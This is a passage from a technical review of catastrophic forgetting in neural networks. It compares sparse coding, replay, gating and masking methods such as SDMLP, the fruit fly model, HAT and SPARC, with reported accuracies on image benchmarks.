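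*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) suggests instead that a random sample captures the regularities of the domain, so new items closely resemble what the network already knows and do not interfere with it. Resemblance alone would increase overlap, but here it also keeps the error small. Pretraining could therefore reduce either factor in the interference formula, or both. Neither effect would help much with the mavericks, whose party contradicts the regularity in the earlier records.

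Replay also separates codes. Murre trained small networks to reproduce ten random patterns of eight numbers, one pattern after another. By the end, they reproduced the earlier patterns less accurately than an untrained network would have. Adding a few randomly chosen old patterns to the training on each new one prevented most of this loss of accuracy. Replaying only the most recent patterns helped much less.

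Murre traced the forgetting to a difference between learning items in the same list and learning them in separate lists. Backpropagation gives items in the same list distinct codes, because the network makes errors until it can tell them apart. Nothing separates the codes of items in different lists, so one list's codes are almost random with respect to another's. About half the hidden units are active for any input, and Murre found that two shared active units could be enough to erase a pattern almost completely.

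Increasing the hidden layer from 5 units to 20 made recall slightly worse. If half the units are active for every input, two random codes share about half of their active units, whatever the size of the layer. Extra units therefore reduce interference only if the codes become sparser as the layer grows.

Murre concluded that every successful method of the time worked by making the hidden codes of different lists more distinct. One of these methods changes only how the data are encoded, using −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. With negative values, the products in the interference formula can cancel, so these codes can be distinct without being sparse.

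Robins studied how replay affects the codes, using measurements of iris flowers. A network with four hidden units learned to reproduce the measurements of 30 irises of one species. It then learned those of 20 irises of another species, one at a time. To replay old data, he mixed five old items into each round of training on a new one. In a variant called pseudorehearsal, he replaced the old items with random inputs and used the network's outputs for them before the new training as targets. With pseudorehearsal, the final error on the first species was about 2% of the error without replay.

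With either kind of rehearsal, the hidden codes became somewhat sharper, and the two species ended up with codes like those that context biasing produces. The two most active units for the first species were the same before and after the new learning in only 11 of 50 runs with real old items and 13 of 50 with pseudorehearsal, so the units often changed roles. Chance would give about eight, since four units make six possible pairs. Robins argued that a network must be free to reorganise its codes in this way, and that sharpening hinders this by strengthening the units that are already most active.

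These results fit the idea that separate codes protect old knowledge, but they are weak evidence for it, because replay also corrects errors on old items directly. A network could retain those items because of the corrections, with the separated codes as a by-product.

### The dispute over generalisation

In 1991, French expected sharpening to reduce a network's ability to generalise, because it forces the input through a bottleneck in which only a few units carry information. He had not yet measured this effect. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and his colleagues disagreed, and at the 1993 workshop Lewandowsky presented simulations in which sparser codes greatly reduced forgetting without harming generalisation.

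Lewandowsky limited this claim to methods like sharpening, which change a network's final weights but not each hidden unit's response function. He found that generalisation did suffer when a method narrowed the range of inputs to which fixed hidden units respond. ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories, has units of this kind. Each has a position in the space of possible inputs, and its activity falls off exponentially with its distance from the current input. Wide ranges let the model generalise but increase interference. If the ranges are narrow enough, each unit responds to practically only one item, and the model becomes a look-up table.

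French's 1994 reply concerned how Lewandowsky and colleagues had measured generalisation. They had shown that sparse codes leave the overall level of output activity largely unchanged. French objected that the pattern of activity across the outputs can still change radically, and gave an example with eight inputs, three hidden units and five outputs:

| Input | Hidden code after sharpening | Target output |
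|---|---|---|
| 11110000 | 100 | 10000 |
| 00111100 | 010 | 00100 |
| 00001111 | 001 | 00001 |

In the sharpened network, each hidden unit comes to drive one output and suppress the others. The second and fourth outputs stay off for any input, so the network's responses vary along three dimensions, whereas an ordinary network's could vary along five. French concluded that the sharpened network would fail to distinguish some new inputs that the ordinary one could.

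The example shows that sharpening can discard information, but not that the information would have been useful. The second and fourth outputs are off in all three training targets, so keeping them off for a new input may well be correct. Settling the question would require comparing accuracy on new items with known answers, and French's 1994 paper does not report such a test for the voting network.

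By 1999, French was citing further work, including a 1998 master's thesis by R. Brander, as evidence that sparse codes reduce forgetting in structured domains but worsen generalisation and discrimination. Discrimination here means telling familiar inputs from new ones, and it can conflict with generalisation. A network that learns to reproduce enough patterns may learn to copy any input. It then handles new inputs perfectly but can no longer recognise which ones it has seen, a failure that Sharkey and Sharkey named catastrophic remembering. Robins checked for this in networks trained on all 150 irises in his dataset. Their average error was 0.158 on random inputs, compared with 0.01 on the irises, so they had not learned to copy any input.

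Robins also tested his rehearsed networks on 20 new irises of the first species. Their error was typically no more than 0.005 higher on these than on the irises they had trained on. A network can therefore have separated codes and still generalise well, at least on a problem this simple. Later experiments on larger networks measured the drawbacks of sparse codes more directly.

### The limits of eight or ten hidden units

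The experiment on voting records used a network with only ten hidden units, but that was enough to show that making codes sparser does not always reduce forgetting. Because the network was so small, French could see why by plotting each unit's average activity.

Small networks are much less useful for estimating how well sparse codes can work. A layer of eight units has room for only four non-overlapping codes of two active units each, so some of the codes for French's eleven associations had to overlap. In a layer of ten units, two random codes with two active units each share at least one active unit 38% of the time. With ten active units out of 1,000, this happens only about 10% of the time, even though each code has five times as many active units.

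Larger networks also have no shortage of codes. Ten active units out of 1,000 can form about 2.6 × 10²³ codes, more than any dataset could use. But activity can still concentrate on a few units, as it did in the voting network.

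## Image experiments with networks that are sparse by design

French used training to push his networks toward sparse codes. Later researchers built sparsity into the network itself with top-k activation, and used layers of 1,000 to 20,000 units instead of eight or ten. The best-known of these networks are SDMLP and a model of the fruit fly's smell circuit, and both work like a memory model from 1988.

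### Sparse distributed memory

Pentti Kanerva proposed sparse distributed memory as a model of human long-term memory. It consists of a large set of units. Each unit has a fixed address, which is a random point in the space of possible inputs, and a row of counters that start at zero.

To store an item, the memory activates every unit whose address is close enough to the input and adds the item's content to those units' counters. To recall something, it activates the units whose addresses are close to the query and adds up their counters. Suppose a picture labelled "cat" activates units 1, 2 and 3, and a picture labelled "dog" activates units 3, 4 and 5. Each picture adds 1 to the counter for its label in its three units, so unit 3 holds one count for each label. If a new picture activates units 1, 3 and 6, their counters add up to two for "cat" and one for "dog", so the memory outputs "cat".

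The stray count for "dog" comes from the shared unit. Storing the dog does not erase the cat, because writing only adds to the counters. But stray counts build up as the memory fills, and eventually they obscure the right answer.

Sparse distributed memory is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer, where the addresses are the incoming weights and the counters are the read-out. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* that random addresses suit random data but not real data. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, so many addresses are too far from any photograph ever to be used. James Keeler proposed a remedy in 1988, which was to activate the k nearest units however far away they are. This is top-k activation.

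### The fruit fly model

The fruit fly model, for which Shen and colleagues proved their separation theorem, is also a sparse distributed memory, although they derived it from the insect's anatomy. It handles an image in four steps:

1. A network trained on other images turns the picture into a list of features: 84 for digits and clothing, 512 for colour photographs.
2. Fixed random connections lead from the features to a layer about 40 times larger, with 3,200 or 20,000 units. Each unit adds up about a tenth of the features.
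3. Top-k activation keeps 160 of the 3,200 units active, or 200 of the 20,000.
4. In training, the model adds the resulting code, multiplied by a learning rate, to the read-out weights of the correct class. All other weights stay frozen.

One photograph changes at most 200 of the two million read-out weights. Shen and colleagues set k to the number of units divided by the number of classes, so the experimenter has to know in advance how many classes the sequence will contain.

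In two class-incremental tests, the model trained on each image once. One test combined the ten handwritten digits with ten kinds of clothing, in ten tasks of two classes. The other split CIFAR-100 into 25 tasks of four classes. All the methods started from the same features. The table shows results from the test with digits and clothing. Memory loss is essentially backward transfer with the sign reversed.

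| Method | Accuracy after the ten digits | Memory loss after all 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19% | nearly 100 points |
| EWC | 58% | 27 points |
| Gradient episodic memory (stores old examples) | 69% | 24 points |
| Replay of generated activity | 77% | 42 points |
| Fly model | 86% | 7 points |

At the end of the sequence, the fly model's accuracy was 75%, 11 points below a network retrained on all the data. On CIFAR-100 it reached 41%, 13 points below the retrained network and at least 15 above every other method. Gradient episodic memory had a slightly negative memory loss on CIFAR-100, so it forgot nothing on average. Its low accuracy must mean it learned the new classes poorly.

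The fly model's resistance to forgetting follows almost directly from its learning rule. Its codes never change and its read-out only adds to its weights, so the final weights are the same whatever the order of the images. The 7-point memory loss therefore arises because each new class is one more possible wrong answer for the old images, not because old weights are damaged. The 11-point gap also comes from the random codes and simple learning rule rather than from learning in sequence.

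Shen and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity by removing the top-k step. On the 20 classes, two versions with dense codes averaged 7% accuracy, barely above the 5% expected from guessing, while two versions with sparse codes averaged 64%. One version in each pair used the fly's additive rule and so cannot forget, which means its failure with dense codes must have another cause. When nearly every unit responds to every image, the average codes of the classes are too similar for the read-out to separate them.

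The other version of each pair used logistic regression, which adjusts the weights of all the classes for every image and so can overwrite what was learned earlier. With sparse codes, logistic regression scored 54% and the additive rule scored 75%. On CIFAR-100, logistic regression scored 21% and the additive rule 41%. Sparse codes were necessary in these tests, but a large part of the benefit came from not changing the other classes' weights.

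### SDMLP: a sparse network that learns its addresses

In SDMLP (sparse distributed memory multi-layer perceptron), Bricken and colleagues train the addresses as well as the read-out. Backpropagation can then move units to where the data are, but it can also move a unit away from old images that depend on it. Much of the design is meant to limit this.

The network's top-k rule subtracts the activity of the (k+1)th most active unit from the k most active units and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the activities (0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5) become (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0). The activity of a unit about to drop out of the top k is therefore already close to zero, and its read-out weights hardly change.

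The network also rescales every input, and every unit's incoming weights, to a length of 1. Otherwise a unit with large weights could be among the most active for nearly every input. For example, the input (0.6, 0.8) produces a sum of 1.0 in a unit whose weights are also (0.6, 0.8), but 1.8 in a unit with weights (3, 0). Rescaling (3, 0) to (1, 0) lowers the second sum to 0.6, so the unit whose weights match the input is more active.

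For the same reason, the units have no biases. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum for every input, so a large one would also keep the unit permanently in the top k. Finally, no weight may be negative.

### Dead units and stale momentum

Top-k activation tends to create dead units. At the start of training, a few units happen to be closest to the data and become active. Only active units learn, so these few move closer while the rest stay where they are. A later task then has few units to use, and its training overwrites what those units had learned.

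SDMLP avoids this by starting with every unit active and lowering k gradually. With 1,000 units, a target k of 10 and a schedule of 100 passes through the data, k is 505 after 50 passes. The inputs and weights are never negative, so all the units respond at first and can move toward the data before they have to compete. The idea comes from the neurotransmitter GABA, which excites young neurons and inhibits mature ones.

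Units can still die later because of the optimiser. Momentum and Adam keep moving a silent unit in the direction of its earlier steps, which is by then out of date. Bricken and colleagues call this problem stale momentum. They think the greater danger comes when the unit becomes active again. RMSProp divides each gradient g by the square root of a running average, v, of squared gradients:

new v = 0.99 · v + 0.01 · g²

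When a unit has been inactive for a long time, v, RMSProp's running average of its squared gradients, is close to zero. The first new gradient, g, raises v to about 0.01 · g². RMSProp divides g by the square root of v, which is about 0.1 · g, so the step is about ten times the learning rate, however small g is. In a simulation with gradients of 0.2, RMSProp scaled the first gradient after a long inactive period to 10, while Adam scaled it to 1. A step as large as RMSProp's can push a unit so far from the data that it never returns to the top k.

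When Bricken and colleagues trained SDMLP directly on the pixels of CIFAR-10, units kept dying under Adam and RMSProp after k had reached its target, but not under plain gradient descent. Units can also die unnoticed in ordinary networks, as when a ReLU network trained with Adam or RMSProp lost up to 95% of its units with little effect on accuracy. The surviving units were enough for a single dataset, but dead units leave less capacity for learning a sequence of tasks.

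### Scores on photographs, digits and clothing

The main test was class-incremental split CIFAR-10. A ConvMixer, an image network pretrained on ImageNet and kept frozen, turned each photograph into 256 features. Bricken and colleagues trained the sparse layer on ImageNet features while lowering k, then reset the read-out and trained the network on the five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn. They trained on each pair for 2,000 passes to encourage forgetting. SDMLP received no task labels and no replayed data.

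They also split CIFAR-100 into 50 pairs of classes, and tested networks without pretraining on the pixels of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST. The table gives final accuracies for networks with 10,000 hidden units. Memory aware synapses (MAS) penalises changes to important weights, as EWC does. SDMLP keeps 10 units active, and the fly model keeps 32 active (64 on Fashion-MNIST).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Digits | Clothing |
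|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | 21% | not reported | 21% (1,000 units) | 21% (1,000 units) |
| EWC | 65% | 16% | 67% | 72% |
| MAS | 67% | 40% | 58% | 34% |
| SDMLP | 71% | 43% | 53% | 52% |
| Fly model | 82% | 58% | 91% | 76% |
| SDMLP with EWC | 86% | 51% | 86% | 72% |
| Joint training on all classes | 93% | 72% | 99% | 90% |

The plain network retained little more than the last pair of classes. SDMLP did far better, but EWC scored higher than SDMLP on both digits and clothing, partly because of the choice of k, the number of units active at once. With 1,000 units, SDMLP scored 69% on digits and 73% on clothing when one unit was active, but 53% on each when ten were. On CIFAR-100, ten active units did better than one, at 39% compared with 32%. Someone who had not yet seen the later tasks would not know which k to choose.

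The fly model beats SDMLP on all four datasets even though its addresses are random, but only with a large layer. With 1,000 units, it scored 70% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on CIFAR-100, about the same as SDMLP's best scores at that size. This fits the theory, since random codes overlap less when the layer is larger and k stays small. The fly model trained on each image only once, while the other networks trained for hundreds or thousands of passes.

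EWC's scores are much higher here than in earlier class-incremental tests, where it did little better than no protection. EWC calculates a weight's importance from the gradients of the loss. If the network answers every example correctly with full confidence, those gradients vanish and EWC assigns no importance to any weight. Bricken and colleagues made the network's answers less confident while EWC estimated importance. In a shorter test on split MNIST, this change and a better-tuned penalty raised EWC's accuracy to 63%, from the roughly 20% that Hsu and colleagues had reported.

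Combining SDMLP with EWC helped a great deal on every dataset. Top-k activation limits which units learn from an image, and EWC protects particular weights within those units. However, unlike SDMLP alone, EWC requires information about when one task ends and another begins.

### What happens when parts are removed

Bricken and colleagues changed one part of SDMLP at a time and repeated the CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 units, ten of them active.

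| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full SDMLP | 63% |
| Negative weights allowed | 57% |
| Momentum added | 54% |
| Top-k without the subtraction | 38% |
| k fixed from the start | 35% |
| Adam | 23% |
| RMSProp | 20% |
| Incoming weights not rescaled | 20% |
| Biases in the hidden layer | 20% |
| Biases in the output layer | 20% |

A network with top-k activation but none of SDMLP's other features scored 29%, only 8 points above the plain network. Its codes were as sparse as SDMLP's, but 55% of its units were dead. Different inputs kept activating the same units, as in French's voting network.

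To measure how specialised the units were, Bricken and colleagues recorded which of the ten classes activated each one and calculated the entropy of that distribution. Entropy ranges from zero, for a unit that responds to only one class, to about 2.3, for a unit that responds equally to all ten. The average, weighted by how often each unit was active, was 0.99 for SDMLP, 1.36 without the subtraction, 1.48 for the ordinary top-k network, 1.96 without rescaling and 2.25 for the plain network. Roughly, a typical active unit responded to fewer than three classes in SDMLP and more than nine in the plain network. Without rescaling, 13 "greedy" units responded to many images from nearly every class.

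Accuracy was higher in the networks with more specialised units. This is better evidence than a sparsity score alone, because it shows whether different classes use different units. But it compares only five networks, and the measurements come from the end of training, so overwriting could have caused some of the mixing rather than resulted from it.

Training on a new pair of classes raises the biases of those two outputs, which makes the network more likely to choose them for every image. This damage is unrelated to overlap between codes. Removing output biases did not help any of the other methods.

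Sparse weights could not replace these features either. When Bricken and colleagues pruned SDMLP's weights, hoping to make its units more selective, the network forgot catastrophically.

### Dependence on fixed features

SDMLP's best scores rely on features that another network has already learned. When Bricken and colleagues instead trained an SDMLP with 10,000 units on raw CIFAR-10 pixels, it reached 42%. Joint training on all ten classes reached 53%. Much of the drop therefore came from how hard it is to learn from pixels with one hidden layer.

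Another experiment kept the frozen features but skipped the sparse layer's own training on ImageNet. With 1,000 units and one active, accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. With 10,000 units and ten active, it rose from 71% to 77%. The larger layer therefore did not need its own ImageNet training, although it still depended on the pretrained ConvMixer.

The more serious limitation is that the features must not change. Bricken and colleagues tried training sparse layers together with a ConvMixer, placing them either between its layers or at the end. Many units died, and the network could not learn in sequence. They believe this happened because the ConvMixer's features kept changing while the sparse units were adapting to them. A unit that no longer matches the features drops out of the top k and then cannot adapt.

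Learning the features and the sparse layer together required much denser codes, even without a task sequence. The combined network matched an ordinary one when trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, but only with at least 250 active units. On the more varied images of ImageNet, even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were too few.

### Newer networks of this kind

*Distillation-Guided Structural Transfer for Continual Learning Beyond Sparse Distributed Memory* (Xue, Ran and colleagues, 2025) extends SDMLP. Its method saves a copy of the network after each task and identifies the units the task activated most often. While the network learns the next task, a penalty keeps the activities of those units, and the network's outputs, close to what the saved copy produces for the same new images. The method stores no old images, but like EWC it needs a signal that a task has ended.

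With 10,000 units, this raised accuracy on split CIFAR-10 from 71% to 81% and improved backward transfer from −0.183 to −0.123. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 32% to 43%, no higher than the 43% Bricken and colleagues had reported for plain SDMLP, perhaps because Xue and colleagues trained four times as long on each task. Adding EWC gave 87% on CIFAR-10, 52% on CIFAR-100 and 86% on digits, within a point of the 2023 results for SDMLP with EWC.

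Which units are matched seems to matter little. Matching the activity of every unit gave 80.6% on CIFAR-10, and matching only the most active ones gave 80.8%. Putting most of the penalty on the outputs worked better than putting it on the hidden units. On a harder sequence, with 200 classes of small photographs, the method scored 25.0% and SDMLP 13.4%. Training was still slow. The network had not finished learning after 200 passes per task, so Xue and colleagues used 2,000.

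*Fly-CL* (Zou, Zang and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the fly model's fixed random codes, but replaces the additive rule with ridge regression. Like Liu and colleagues' method, it uses running totals to fit the read-out to all the data so far, so sparse codes are no longer the main protection against forgetting. The codes still make the classes easier to tell apart and reduce computation. Zou and colleagues report accuracy as good as or better than that of leading methods, with much less training time.

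Random codes can also determine which part of a larger system learns. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, attach several small trainable modules, or experts, to a large pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. A random expansion of the model's features determines which expert handles an image. On streams in which old and new classes mix, final accuracy was 6.9 points higher than that of the best competing method on CIFAR-100 and 24.6 points higher on a set of bird photographs. *FlyPrompt* (2026) uses similar routing and reports 86.8% on CIFAR-100, against 80.9% for the best competing method. These scores are far above the fly model's 58%, but they come from much stronger pretrained models and different streams, so they do not show how much the random codes contribute.

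In a more controlled comparison, Yan and colleagues simulated a network with 2,000 units, 5% of them active, that learned 100 artificial smells in five stages. Every version used the same fixed sparse codes. With a single read-out, accuracy on the smells seen so far averaged 28.9% over the five stages. Dividing the read-out among five experts raised it to 39.9%, so the sparse codes alone had left a good deal of interference.

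*Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) uses sparse distributed memory itself as a fast memory for learning from a few examples. The addresses are fixed and random, and gradient descent trains only the stored values. To bring dead units into use, the paper suggests adding small random amounts to their addresses.

*Episodic looking* (2026) allows more of the network to learn. A fixed random projection of the input chooses the k active units, and a separate set of trainable weights determines how active they are. Training can then change the strength of a code but not which units it uses, so learning a new item cannot push an old item's units out of the top k. This holds only while the input to the layer stays the same. If trainable layers below it changed their features, the projection would choose different units, as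 happens in SDMLP.

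## Image experiments that assign different units to different tasks

In the fruit fly model and SDMLP, the input alone determines which units are active, so tasks with similar inputs can share units. Other methods are designed to make different tasks use different units. Some need a task label for every image, even at test time. Others need only a signal when the task changes, and a few need neither.

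### Random gates

*Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization* (Masse, Grant and Freedman, 2018) introduced context-dependent gating, which silences a different random set of hidden units for each task. A silenced unit passes on neither activity nor error, so its weights don't change.

Suppose a network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and each task silences a random 80% of them. Each task then uses 200 units per layer, and two tasks share 40 of these on average. A weight between the two hidden layers changes only if the units at both ends are active, which happens in 4% of tasks (0.2 × 0.2). The weights that the first task used there survive as follows:

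| Later tasks | Share of the first task's weights that no later task has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 9 | 69% |
| 99 | 2% |

Weights that connect to the input pixels or the outputs are more likely to change, because the rule does not gate either of those layers. Each later task has a 20% chance of changing such a weight, so only 13% are unchanged after nine later tasks.

By this calculation, random gates should protect a short sequence much better than a long one, and the results fit. On the five tasks of split MNIST, gating was nearly perfect. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) reports the scores that Masse and colleagues obtained after 100 tasks of permuted MNIST. Gating alone averaged about 61%, compared with 70% for a more efficient version of EWC and 82% for synaptic intelligence (SI). Like EWC,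 SI penalises changes to important weights, but it estimates their importance during training, from how much changes to each weight lowered the loss.

Combining gating with SI raised accuracy above 90%. A likely reason is that, with gating, each weight between the hidden layers is used for only about four of the 100 tasks, so the penalty has fewer conflicting requirements to balance. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that gating needed weight protection even on permuted MNIST, an easy case for separate codes.

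With only two tasks, the gates need not overlap at all. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a network in which the experimenters set each hidden unit's bias by hand. The bias was positive for one task and negative for the other, so ReLU silenced the unit during the other task. The network learned the tasks one after the other and no longer forgot the first. An ordinary network trained on both tasks mixed together developed a similar division of units on its own.

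### Masks that the network learns

Random gates take no account of what tasks have in common. Serrà and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (HAT), let the network learn which units each task should use. Every unit has a trainable number e for each task, and its activity in that task is multiplied by

a = σ(s · e)

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. If e is 0.5, a is 0.62 when s is 1 and 0.99995 when s is 20. If e is −0.5, the values are 0.38 and 0.00005. A large s therefore turns the mask into something close to an on-off switch.

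After each task, HAT stores the mask and limits how much later training can change the weights between units that the task used. Later tasks can still use the features those units learned without damaging them. A penalty on the number of units in use keeps some free for later tasks, but once the free units run out, the network can hardly learn. *AdaHAT* (2026) replaces the strict limits with small, adaptive changes to old weights, and it outperformed HAT, especially on long sequences.

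PackNet assigns individual weights, rather than whole units, to different tasks. After each task, it prunes the least important weights, freezes the rest, and trains the pruned weights on the next task. NISPA keeps the network sparse from the start, gradually marking units as stable and freezing the connections between them. Progressive networks avoid running out of space by adding a new network for each task.

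Bhat, Niesten and colleagues (2025) compare these methods with their own, SPARC, in *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates*. SPARC gives each task its own small subnetwork. To save space, the subnetworks share some of their filters, which are small groups of weights that detect the same pattern at every position in an image. The shared filters change slowly, as a running average of what the network learns from the tasks. The tests split CIFAR-100 into five tasks and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into ten.

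| Method | Parameters on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental | Tiny ImageNet, task-incremental | Tiny ImageNet, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.2 million | 40.5% | 17.5% | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| Progressive networks | 216.7 million | 74.0% | not reported | 67.8% | not reported |
| PackNet | 33.6 million | 72.4% | not reported | 60.5% | not reported |
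| NISPA | 8.8 million | 65.4% | not reported | 59.6% | not reported |
| SPARC | 1.0 million | 75.5% | 49.0% | 65.7% | 32.3% |
| Joint training | 11.2 million | 86.2% | 70.6% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

When task labels are available, separate subnetworks come fairly close to the performance of joint training. SPARC needs far fewer parameters than the other methods, but its size grows with every new task.

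### Choosing a subnetwork without a label

SPARC's class-incremental scores are much lower than its task-incremental scores, even though both come from the same trained network. Without a task label, SPARC runs each image through every subnetwork and picks the class with the highest output. The right subnetwork must therefore classify the image correctly and also produce a higher output than all the others. Among images that the right subnetwork classified correctly, it also produced the highest output for about 65% with five subnetworks and 49% with ten (the class-incremental score divided by the task-incremental score).

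The subnetworks' outputs are hard to compare because each subnetwork trained only on its own task. Suppose the network is shown an image of a cat. The subnetwork trained on cats outputs 6 for "cat", and another, which never saw a cat, outputs 8 for "truck", so the network answers "truck". If the first subnetwork's outputs usually run up to 10 and the second's up to 20, the 8 is the weaker response relative to its range. SPARC corrects for this by dividing each subnetwork's final weights by its highest typical output and multiplying them by 5. The outputs become 3 for "cat" and 2 for "truck", and the network correctly answers "cat".

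This rescaling can't train a subnetwork to distinguish its own classes from classes it wasn't trained on. Bhat and colleagues also tested a version with no shared filters, which removes all interference between subnetworks. On CIFAR-100, its class-incremental accuracy was 51.6%, against 49.1% for SPARC in the same comparison. Even with 24.9 million parameters, it reached only 54.3%, far below the 70.6% of joint training. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from something other than overwriting old weights.

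Van de Ven and colleagues note that without a task label, these methods need a separate way to identify the task, and that this has proved difficult. One approach is to infer the task from the image, as Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2021) do in *Avoiding Catastrophe*. They give each hidden unit several extra sets of weights, which they call active dendrites after the branches through which neurons receive signals. These weights respond to a prototype, or typical input, of the current task, and they strengthen or weaken the unit's activation before a top-k step selects which units stay active. At test time, the network uses the stored prototype closest to the image.

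They trained this network on up to 100 tasks of permuted MNIST, and it outperformed gating alone without receiving a task label at test time. However, the task is easy to infer in permuted MNIST because each scrambling rule moves the bright centre of the image to different pixels. Prototypes would identify the task less reliably in split MNIST, where a 1 from the first task can look much like a 7 from the fourth.

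*A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) replays stored images to train each task's part of the network to reject images from other tasks. It uses HAT's masks to protect the features each task has learned. The stored images provide comparisons between tasks, which are missing when each task is trained separately.

### Inhibition between active units

A training penalty can encourage separate codes without fixing in advance which units belong to which task. Aljundi, Rohrbach and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Selfless Sequential Learning*, penalise units for being active at the same time. For each image, the penalty on a layer is

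Σ_{i≠j} h_i · h_j · exp(−(i − j)²/2σ²) · exp(−(α_i + α_j))

where h_i is the activity of unit i. The first two factors make active units inhibit each other. If one unit's activity is 2 and another's is 0.5, the slope of their product is 0.5 for the strong unit and 2 for the weak one. Gradient descent therefore pushes the weak unit down four times as hard, and it is likely to fall silent first.

The third factor limits inhibition to units near each other in the layer, so several distant units can stay active together. The fourth reduces inhibition for units that were important to earlier tasks. α_i measures how strongly a change in unit i would have affected the loss on those tasks. If α_i is 3, inhibition to and from that unit shrinks to 5% of its normal strength or less. Without this reduction, a new image that resembles old ones would activate the units important to earlier tasks, and those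 units would suppress all the others. Training on the new task would then have to use those units and change their weights.

Aljundi and colleagues tested each part of their method in networks that also used MAS to protect important weights. They used a permuted MNIST sequence with five tasks and a CIFAR-100 sequence with ten tasks, each with its own output layer.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
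|---|---|---|
| MAS alone | 92.7% | 55.1% |
| MAS with inhibition | 95.8% | 55.3% |
| MAS with local inhibition | 96.0% | 56.1% |
| MAS with discounted inhibition | 95.9% | 61.0% |
| MAS with local, discounted inhibition | 95.8% | 63.3% |
| Joint training | 97.3% | 71.0% |

On permuted MNIST, all four forms of inhibition helped about equally, because the images differ so much between tasks that new ones would hardly activate old units anyway. On the photographs, inhibition barely helped without the discount. When tasks look alike, making codes sparser is not enough. The penalty also has to direct new learning away from units that earlier tasks need.

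Another test separated the effect of inhibition from that of weight protection. The network learned CIFAR-100 from a stream that drew two thirds of its images from one group of ten classes and a third from the rest. The favoured group changed over time. For networks without MAS, the table shows average accuracy on each group just after the stream had favoured it and at the end.

| Method, without MAS | Just after training on the group | At the end | Loss |
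|---|---|---|---|
| No inhibition | 69.2% | 65.2% | 4.1 points |
| Local inhibition | 72.1% | 63.5% | 8.6 points |
| Local, discounted inhibition | 73.0% | 70.8% | 2.3 points |

MAS without inhibition finished at 66.3%, so discounted inhibition helped more than weight protection did. But about two thirds of its advantage over the unprotected network came from higher accuracy on newly learned groups, before any forgetting. Old classes also kept reappearing in the stream, which works like replay. And the stream was not entirely free of task boundaries, because the method recalculated each unit's importance just before every change in the mix.

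### Dropout that favours unused units

Dropout silences randomly chosen units during training. In its ordinary form it works against separation, because a network that cannot rely on any one unit spreads each task over more of them. Aljundi and colleagues excluded it from their comparison for this reason. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity and heterogeneous dropout for continual learning in the null space*, instead make dropout depend on how often each unit was active in earlier tasks. The chance of keeping unit j is

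exp(−π · A_j / A_max)

where A_j counts how often the unit has been active, A_max is the count for the most active unit in the layer, and π sets the strength. With π = 1, the network always keeps a unit that has never been active, but keeps the most active unit only 37% of the time. With π = 3, that falls to 5%. New tasks therefore tend to use units that old ones left idle. The method needs to know when a task ends, but it does not need a label at test time to choose the units.

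Abbasi and colleagues combine this form of dropout with top-k activation and gradient projection, which removes from each training step the part that would change a layer's response to old inputs. The four-unit read-out example shows why separate codes help here. Suppose the old code is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the new one is (0, 1, 1, 0). A step along the new code would change the old answer, so projection turns it into (−0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This step leaves the old answer unchanged but moves the new one only three quarters as far as the original step would. If the new code were (0, 0, 1, 1), projection would remove nothing. Projection protects the old answer in both cases, but it slows new learning less when the codes overlap less. Abbasi and colleagues report that sparsity and this form of dropout significantly improved projection over long sequences.

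### Top-down signals instead of task labels

Sparse-recurrent deep feedback control, a 2023 method, needs neither task labels nor a signal that a task has ended. During training, each hidden unit receives the usual input from the layer below, plus a correction from above that pushes the network's output towards the correct answer. A top-k rule then keeps the units with the strongest combined activity, and only these change their incoming weights from the layer below, so which units learn depends on both the image and its correct answer. Training also adjusts connections within each layer that determine which units stay silent when others are active. At test time the network uses neither the corrections nor these connections.

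Its developers compared it with ordinary training, EWC and SI on split MNIST over a wide range of learning rates, because a network that learns slowly also forgets slowly. In the domain-incremental test, where the network classifies digits as even or odd, it clearly beat ordinary training and did about as well as EWC, while SI had the highest peak performance. In the class-incremental test it had the best peak and average performance, but EWC and SI were weak comparisons there, since methods that only penalise weight changes usually do badly in that setting. When the networks learned digits and then clothing, EWC and SI did better overall.

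Neither the top-k rule nor the connections within layers improved accuracy much alone, but together they did. In the domain-incremental test, the top-k rule alone produced well-separated codes without reducing forgetting. Accuracy instead tracked how much further apart the codes were for digits with different answers than for digits with the same answer. The full method used one group of units for even digits and another for odd digits, and reused both groups in every task. Giving each of the five tasks its own units would have been less useful, because the tasks share two answers. In the class-incremental test, where every digit needs its own answer, the full method separated the digits more than the other versions did.

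### Shared units for similar classes, with replay

Several image systems let similar classes share units and rely on replay to protect them. SCoMMER, from Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz (2023), in *Sparse Coding in a Dual Memory System for Lifelong Learning*, has four main parts:

- a buffer of 200 or 500 stored images for replay
- top-k activation, applied to whole filters
- a second copy of the network, called the long-term memory, whose weights are a slow running average of the first copy's
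- semantic dropout, which tends to keep the units that have often been active for an image's class

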